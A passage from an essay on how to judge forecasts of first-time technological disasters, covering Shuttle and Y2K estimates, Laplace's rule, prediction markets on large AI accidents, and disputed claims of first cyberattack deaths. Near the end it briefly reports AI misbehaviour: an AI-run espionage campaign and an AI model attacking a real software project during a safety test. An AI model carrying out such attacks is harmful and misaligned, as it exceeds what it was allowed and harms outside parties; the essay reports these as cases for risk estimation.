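The historical cases are too few and too different from one another for statistical analysis, but we can still compare them by whether the forecasters stated a probability, had measured data on failures, checked the forecast before its deadline, allowed for how people would respond, and defined a threshold. None of these features separates calibrated predictions from the rest in every case.

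| Feature | Where it went with accuracy | Where it failed to predict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | NASA's engineers: 1 in 100 per Shuttle flight | Snow: nuclear explosions a "certainty"; Yardeni: 70% for a severe recession |
| Measured failure data | Late tests of embedded chips before 2000 | Reactor Safety Study: core-melt rate about four times too low |
| Check before the deadline | Anderson's survey of Cambridge's computers | WMD Commission's progress report, which kept the warning of an attack |
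| Allowance for people's response | The 1966 commission on automation | Jenkins and Sherman: too high whether or not Britain adopted the microchip |
| Defined threshold | Metaculus: 0.5% for a $1 billion AI cyberattack | Crootof: a clear test, but wrong; Marcus: a loose one, but arguably right |

Stating a probability and a threshold makes a prediction possible to score, but not necessarily accurate. NASA's managers stated both as clearly as the engineers did, but were far less accurate.

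Measured data limited the size of a forecast's error but did not guarantee a good forecast. The Reactor Safety Study, which used failure records, was wrong by a factor of about four, while NASA's managers, who had no sound calculation, were wrong by a factor of about 1,500. Tests of embedded chips shortly before 2000 cut the expected failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000. Data helps less when people disagree about which data applies, as Klotz and Fouchier did over laboratory escapes.

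An early check can improve a poor forecast if it tests how likely the predicted harm is. Anderson looked for faulty machines, found that he could work around every one, and published a less alarming and better forecast. The WMD Commission instead graded governments' preparations. The grades were useful, but they didn't measure whether attacks were as likely as the commission had said.

Many people also ignored available checks. Quiggin points out that programs must have made date errors in every leap year since the 1960s, and that nobody asked why these had caused so little trouble. The aluminium plant that shut down at the end of 1996 is a counterexample, but it was only one plant, while forecasters were predicting thousands of failures.

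Forecasters had the most trouble allowing for how other people would respond. The 1966 commission succeeded because it asked what would happen to demand and working hours as well as to machines. But allowing for a response can also make a prediction almost impossible to disprove, as when a warning holds "unless governments act" and nobody defines how much action is enough.

### Who gets the blame

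Some forecasters had the evidence and still gave poor numbers because their jobs did not reward accuracy. In Quiggin's account of the Year 2000 bug, the incentive was to avoid blame. Suppose a repair costs £1 million, and without it there is a 1% chance of a £20 million failure. The expected loss is only £200,000, so it is cheaper to wait. But if people will blame a manager for the failure and not for the repair bill, the manager has good reason to pay for the repair.

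The threat of lawsuits made this worse. Quiggin thought an organisation that skipped the repairs and then had a breakdown was virtually certain to lose in court, because juries have little sympathy for people who ignore a known risk. He used this to explain why the panic was strongest in English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, though he accepted that a shared language also spread the alarm. Nobody sued over wasted money afterwards, and Australia's only official account of its effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

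People who issue warnings have motives of their own. Pinker argued that pessimists get credit for being serious. Thomas, who defends the Year 2000 repairs, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services. He adds that some exaggeration was necessary to get people to act. That may be true, but listeners then learn to discount the next warning.

Tetlock describes a different pressure, which pushes experts towards confidence. If one expert is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a coup and another thinks things will probably stay as they are, a television producer will choose the first. Newspapers likewise chose Anderson's alarming forecasts over the reassuring ones.

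Operators have the opposite incentive, and NASA's managers, the Atomic Energy Commission and Fouchier all had reasons to prefer a low number. An estimate that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves extra weight. NASA's engineers, for example, depended on the Shuttle for their work but still put the risk a thousand times higher than their managers did. We can use a forecaster's motive to guess the direction of an error, but not its size.

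Quiggin suggested giving someone the official job of disagreeing, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against proposed saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin doubted that an official sceptic would have stopped the overspending on the Year 2000 bug, but thought one might have reduced it. At a company that runs reactors or laboratories, the equivalent would be someone whose job is to argue that an accident could happen.

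### Disasters without a dated prediction

A list of failed predictions includes the false alarms but omits the disasters that nobody predicted. Apart from Covid-19, whose cause remains in dispute, hardly any of the large accidents described so far followed a dated prediction. Several, including the Fukushima meltdowns and the 2010 Flash Crash, did follow undated warnings.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which cost large American firms billions of dollars, is a recent example. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside Windows. The program supplied 20 pieces of data, but a faulty update made it look for a 21st, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and hospitals postponed treatment. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of Windows computers.

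Thomas had warned of this kind of failure in his 2017 lecture on the Year 2000 bug. He argued that the risk of catastrophic failure was much higher than in 1999, because companies had removed spare capacity from their supply chains and linked them more tightly. He listed "the growing dependence of multiple systems on identical software components" as one of the weak points. He gave no date, probability or threshold, so his warning has no Brier score.

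The prediction was still informative because it described a cause that people could address. A company that took it seriously could have used different security software on its backup computers or insisted on receiving updates in stages. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages after the outage. Musk's 2014 comment, by contrast, gave two deadlines but described the event only as "something seriously dangerous", which was too vague for any engineer to use in deciding what to change.

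One outage does not prove that Thomas was right about the overall risk. He also named satellite navigation and encryption as weak points, which raised the chance that at least one of the things he named would fail. Most companies recovered within days, so some people would not call the outage a catastrophe. His warning was good evidence of how a large failure might happen, but much weaker evidence of how often to expect one.

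Thomas argued that companies repaired their computers before 2000 because the deadline was fixed, and that without a similar deadline they would go on neglecting badly designed software. Anyone who wants people to act therefore has a reason to attach a date to a warning, even without evidence for the date. The date of the Year 2000 bug came from the calendar, but Wiener's "ten to twenty years" was, by his own account, a guess.

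## How to treat claims about a first incident

In December 2012 the American security company IID predicted that criminals would commit murders through internet-connected devices by 2014. In September 2020 newspapers reported that a woman in Germany had become the first person to die because of a cyberattack. In June 2025, after a London hospital linked a patient's death to another attack, a security adviser warned that such deaths would happen again on a larger scale. These are separate claims that a first event will happen by a date, that it has happened, and that worse will follow. Evidence for one may be of no use in judging the others.

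### Estimating from years without an event

A forecaster with no past cases to count can still use the number of years in which the event did not happen. The usual method, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes no prior knowledge of the event's annual probability and treats every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* years in a row without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* such years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). So after *n* years without the event, the chance that the next *m* years also pass without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the chance of at least one event in those *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

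The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead of a best estimate. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of *n* years without an incident is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *h* gives roughly 3/*n*. If the hazard were any higher, the chance of *n* years without an incident would have been less than 5%.

In 1960, C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. By then they had existed for 15 years without an explosion of the kind he meant. With *n* = 15 and *m* = 10, Laplace's rule gives a 10/26, or 38%, chance of at least one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 20% a year; the exact limit is 18%, or about 86% over the decade. Snow's certainty required 37% a year, and at that rate the chance of no such explosion in the first 15 years would have been one in 1,000. He could be right only if the danger had grown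 sharply, as he believed it had.

Laplace's rule is a crude starting point, and its estimates are often too high. With no record to go on, it gives any imaginable event a 50% chance of happening in the first year. It also gives the same 38% chance to an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere and to one that destroys a capital city, although the second must be rarer.

### Exposure, near misses and smaller events

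Both formulas treat every year alike. Suppose the 1960s had four times as many weapon-years (one weapon in existence for one year) as the whole period before. The decade then counts as 60 years of average past exposure instead of ten, and Laplace's rule gives 60/76, or 79%. No explosion happened, so this correction would have made the forecast worse. The correction assumes that each weapon stays as dangerous as before, but engineers may be making weapons safer while factories produce more of them.

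Near misses can move an estimate in either direction. At the end of 1970, after 25 quiet years, Laplace's rule gave a 28% chance of an accidental explosion in the next ten. By then American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland. If each crash had a 50% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the expected number over 25 years was one, or 4% a year, which implies 34% over the next decade. If each had only a 1% chance, the figure for the decade is 0.8%. An engineer who has examined the bombs can say which of these is closer to the truth, and no amount of counting years can. (The calculation uses only these two crashes, and a full list would raise both figures.)

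A third method extrapolates from small events to large ones. An online essay, *The curve of AI death*, proposes that deaths caused by AI will follow a power law, as deaths from plagues do. Under a power law, the number of events that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), so large events are rarer when *a* is larger. Suppose that 20 AI accidents a year each kill at least one person. Accidents that kill at least 100 would then happen twice a year if *a* is 0.5, once in five years if *a* is 1, and once in 50 years if *a* is 1.5. Nobody can measure *a* well until some large accidents have happened, which is too late to forecast the first one. The method also fails if small and large events have different causes, as chatbot deaths and attacks on a power grid do.

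### Are the odds stacked against a first event?

Pinker used a simpler rule when he bet against Rees. He wrote, in a line Rees quotes, that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". Laplace's rule also makes the event less likely than not as long as the deadline is no further ahead than the record goes back, because *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) is below 50% whenever *m* is less than *n* + 1. Snow's explosions, Yudkowsky's nanoweapons and Crootof's election deepfake all turned out as Pinker's rule would suggest.

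The rule is weaker for new technologies because their records are short. After three years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a 56% chance of one in the next five. "Stacked against" is also vague, since it could describe a 40% chance or a 0.01% chance.

A bigger limitation is that Pinker's rule applies to one named event at a time. If 100 different disasters without precedent each had an independent 1% chance of happening this decade, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. Someone who followed the rule and bet against each disaster would win nearly every bet but would probably lose at least one.

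### Manifold's curve for a large AI accident

Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet mostly with play money, have bet in *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* on when AI will directly cause a single incident that does $1 billion of damage or kills 100 people. The rules count each death as $10 million of damage, exclude ordinary software bugs, and generally exclude swings in share prices.

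The prices are cumulative, so comparing one year with another requires converting them to annual hazards. If *P* is the chance of an incident by the end of a year and *Q* the chance by the end of the year before, the annual hazard is (*P* − *Q*)/(1 − *Q*). For 2027, the October prices give (0.45 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 27%. The April prices come from a copy of the page that Manifold published on 7 April 2025, and the October prices are from 30 October.

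| By the end of | Price, April 2025 | Annual hazard | Price, October 2025 | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

In April, traders' bets implied a hazard that fell to 4% in 2029 and then jumped to 36% in 2030, a pattern that no sensible theory of AI risk predicts. Only about 70 people had traded, and probably few of them had checked that their bets on different years were consistent.

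Between April and October the price for 2025 fell from 15% to 8%, while the price for 2030 stayed at 71%. Most of the drop for 2025 happened because less of the year was left. In April nearly nine months remained, and a 15% chance over that time is a rate of about 20% a year. At that rate, the chance for the last two months was about 4%, so the October price was higher than the passage of time would suggest. A quiet summer should have lowered the price for 2030 only to about 67%. The unchanged price implied slightly more danger in later years, or just that nobody had traded.

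The October curve also gives a standard for judging later prices. If no qualifying incident happens by the end of 2026, the curve implies a 61% chance for 2030. A price well above that would mean traders had raised their estimates for the years after 2026.

How much a year without an incident should lower later estimates depends on how likely the forecaster thought an incident was that year. Suppose a forecaster finds two theories equally credible, one with a 30% chance of a first incident each year and the other with a 5% chance. The chance of an incident within five years is then 53%. After a year without one, the probability of the 30% theory falls from 50% to 42%, and the chance of an incident in the remaining four years is 43%. A little over half of the fall from 53% to 43% comes from having less time left, and the rest comes from the 30% theory being less likely.

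A year without an incident doesn't help us choose between theories that both expect the danger to come later. Forecasters who expect the risk to rise should therefore say in advance which year would change their minds if it passed without an incident, since otherwise no quiet year would count against their forecast.

Other Manifold questions have had even less trading. In May 2026, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* stood at 25% for damage above $100 million that year, with 26 traders. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April, with only seven traders, which makes its price closer to a few people's opinions than to a market estimate.

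Traders were already arguing about what would count. One asked whether the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 might qualify if ChatGPT had written the faulty code. The question's creator was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted, but he thought an accident should clearly count if people had failed to check on an AI as their contract required. Metaculus' similar question excludes disasters caused by such negligence, so the same accident could count as the first incident on one site but not on the other.

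### A digital Pearl Harbor

For decades, forecasters have predicted a catastrophic cyberattack, often comparing it to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In December 2002, the research company IDC predicted that a major act of cyberterrorism in 2003 would disrupt the economy and cripple the internet for at least a day or two (Frauenheim 2002, *IDC*). IDC's chief research officer said that about seven of its ten annual predictions usually came true. He counted "Web services hype reaches hysteria levels" among the previous year's correct predictions.

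Six weeks later, on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers. Within ten minutes it had reached 90% of the machines it could infect, according to figures published by USENIX, a computing association. Nobody has shown that terrorists released it, and the internet did not stop for a day, so IDC's prediction failed. Slammer was still a near miss, because a worm that exploited a more widespread flaw could have infected the whole internet in about 15 minutes.

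Two surveys of experts gave longer deadlines. In one, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005), 66% of 1,286 respondents agreed in late 2004 that at least one "devastating attack" would hit the internet's infrastructure or the American power grid within ten years, and 11% disagreed. SC Media's *The terrorists are coming… In ten years!* linked the result to the "electronic pearl harbor" and noted that the survey had not defined "devastating". Nothing most people would call devastating had happened to either target by late 2014.

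The 66% is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of the attack. If those who agreed gave the attack a 60% chance and the rest gave it 10%, the average forecast was 43%.

For *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), Pew Research Center asked again, with a much better threshold. The question was whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself. "Widespread harm" meant significant loss of life, or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Of the 1,642 people who chose to respond, 61% said yes. The closest case is probably NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. That is below the threshold, so the 39% who said no were probably right.

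The written answers show that not everyone who said yes was predicting the event in the question. Some thought it had already happened and cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Dave Kissoondoyal, a businessman who said yes, wrote that he would not say an attack would have caused widespread harm, only that "the risks will be there". Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected billions in damage that would build up slowly until people accepted it as a normal cost. His prediction was less dramatic than the event in the question and fits the following decade better.

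The sceptics expected security to improve and the threat of retaliation to deter governments. They thought some attackers would rather exploit a weakness quietly than cause a disaster that would lead someone to fix it. They also pointed out that people who profit from fear had exaggerated the danger.

### The first death from a cyberattack

IID was one of the companies with something to gain, because it sold security services. Its *Ubiquitous Internet Connections Will Allow Death By Device* (2012) suggested that a murderer might reprogram a pacemaker, take over a car's controls or shut off an intravenous drip. It also predicted that someone would attack something like a power grid and do billions of dollars of damage. IID's president, Rod Rasmussen, argued that people eventually use every new way to kill. He may be right, but his argument gives no reason to expect the first case within two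 years.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, cited the murder prediction in a 2014 threat assessment. Less than three months before the deadline, The Independent's *Cyber crime* reported that there were no proven cases. Rasmussen replied that if the murder did not happen that year, it probably would within the next few. He added that "death by internet" was already a reality, because online blackmail had led to suicides. He had moved the deadline and replaced the murder with an event much easier to show, and either change would have made the prediction harder to refute.

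Newspapers did call one case, in September 2020, a first death. Ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays) had disabled the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, so an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal instead. Doctors could not treat her for an hour, and she died that night, according to TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation.

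The New York Times called a woman's death after a ransomware attack the first known death from a cyberattack. Schneier on Security's *Documented Death from a Ransomware Attack* (2020), a post on a respected expert's blog, presented the claim as fact in its title. In November the chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that the delay in her treatment had made no difference and that her illness was the only cause of death. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, noted that Microsoft had cited the death in a blog post that same month, after the investigation had closed. A colleague of Hartmann's made a weaker statement to TechTarget, saying only that investigators could not establish a causal link. On either prosecutor's account, the first reports were wrong to present the cause as known.

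The later London case has better evidence. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood and other samples for hospitals, and delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack (Digital Health News, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). The hospital did not claim that the patient would otherwise have lived, and it withheld the patient's age and the date of death, citing confidentiality.

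The London death is therefore a first if the attack only has to have contributed to it, but may not be if the patient would have died anyway. Such harm can also be slow to come to light. Official figures in November 2024 recorded no cases of severe harm, but figures released two months later recorded two.

The true first victim may never be identified. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used insurance records to compare patients in those hospitals, before and during each attack, with patients at hospitals elsewhere in the same state. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the published version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That is an increase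 from about three deaths per 100 patients to four. SecureWorld (2024) reports the researchers' estimate that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

Some of those patients probably died before the woman in Düsseldorf. No doctor could have identified them, because three of every four deaths would have happened anyway. The study also suggests that journalists were wrong to concentrate on ambulances that had to go elsewhere. The researchers found the extra deaths among people already in the attacked hospitals, and no increase among patients admitted to neighbouring ones.

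### Reported firsts in AI

Claims about AI depend on similar qualifications. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign and described it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. People still chose the targets and approved important steps, so the claim depends on what "substantial" means. "Documented" also matters, because Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, while few victims can tell whether a person or a program broke in. The report is good evidence that such attacks were possible by 2025 but weak evidence that none had happened earlier.

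In July 2026 an AI model attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that no harm resulted. This might be the first AI attack on an outsider, but anyone counting damage should record it as a near miss. It is useful to forecasters mainly because investigators could replay the scenario and examine what the model did, which is rarely possible after an attack outside a test.

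Coincidental failures can also be mistaken for a first incident. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations within a week, and many people wondered whether AI was responsible. The Associated Press reported that neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch flaws it had found, and rushed patches can cause faults. To be consistent, anyone who counts that as AI harm should also count equally indirect harm from other technologies, which few forecasters would do.

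### How much one event should change an estimate

Laplace's rule also shows how much a first event should raise an estimate of risk. After *k* events in *n* years, the estimated chance of an event in the next year is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a technology has 19 quiet years and then a disaster in the twentieth, the estimate rises from 1/21 to 2/22 (about 5% to 9%). One event roughly doubles the estimate for someone who began with no other information.

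The more information an estimate rests on, the less a new incident should change it. If an estimate already rests on ten comparable events, one more soon afterwards raises it by about a tenth. The largest changes come when the old estimate was an untested calculation. Suppose that before the first Shuttle flight, an observer saw a 90% chance that NASA's managers were right to put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and a 10% chance that the engineers were right to put it at 1 in 100. The observer's overall estimate would have been about 1 in 1,000. After the loss of Challenger on the 25th flight, the observer should have been 99% sure that the engineers were right, and the estimate should have risen tenfold.

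A higher rate of similar events does not mean that larger ones will follow. People also make repairs after a disaster, as NASA did after both Shuttle accidents. So a first event can be evidence both that a technology was more dangerous than people thought and that it will soon be safer.

Reports often multiply after a first case because people start looking. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). According to a later roundup, its editor saw reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched for earlier cases there, so the resulting cluster was partly a product of that search (AI Incident Database, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor with about 17,600 incidents and hazards, but one entry is a speech in which China's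 security minister warned about AI. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in reports comes from growth in coverage.

Evidence about changing conditions is usually more informative than a single event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. In October 2026, the OECD recorded a campaign in which a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Anthropic had reported a campaign with about 30 targets the year before. These two cases do not establish a trend of escalation, because the earlier one was espionage by a state and the websites may have been easier targets.

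Saif Abed, the adviser who commented on the London death, predicted that such deaths would recur, "likely at scale", unless political leaders gave the problem more priority. His prediction was plausible because hospitals share suppliers such as Synnovis. But he gave no date or number, and neither could be estimated from one patient's death.

Human extinction needs separate treatment because no one could ever observe a record that includes it, however high the risk has been. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the formulas suggest, and philosophers disagree about how much weaker. This problem does not apply to disasters with many survivors. If an accident had killed a million people, billions of others would know about it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence of safety.

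### A checklist and a rule for acting

A reader who meets a claim about a first incident can work through these steps:

1. Write down the event, the threshold and the deadline. For a death, decide whether the technology must have caused it or only contributed.
2. Find out when the record begins, and compare past exposure with the exposure expected before the deadline.
3. Look for near misses, and ask an engineer how close each one came.
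4. If somebody reports that the event has happened, wait for the investigation. Düsseldorf took two months and London a year.
5. Ask whether earlier cases could have gone unnoticed.
6. Before raising an estimate, check how much evidence it already rested on and what people have repaired since.

These steps aren't enough to decide whether to take precautions, because that also depends on costs. The usual rule is to act when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that the precaution would avoid, exceeds the cost of the precaution. A backup that would prevent half the damage therefore justifies half as much spending as one that would prevent all of it. Any harm that the precaution causes is added to its cost.

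McGlave and her colleagues found that about 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, or roughly 0.7% a year. If offline records would save a hospital $20 million in an attack, they are worth up to about $130,000 a year. Attacks on healthcare providers more than doubled over that period, so a hospital deciding now should probably use a higher rate.

For an event without precedent, it is easier to start by dividing the precaution's annual cost by the avoidable loss, which gives the break-even annual hazard. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and would avoid a $50 million loss is worthwhile if the hazard is above 2% a year. After 20 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives 4.5% for the next year, so the precaution is worth buying unless better evidence puts the hazard below 2%. After 150 quiet years with steady exposure, even the upper limit from the rule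 of three is only 2%, and the owner can reasonably skip the precaution. At 4.5%, the odds against the event are about 21 to 1, so Pinker's rule would be correct, but the precaution would still be worth more than twice its cost.
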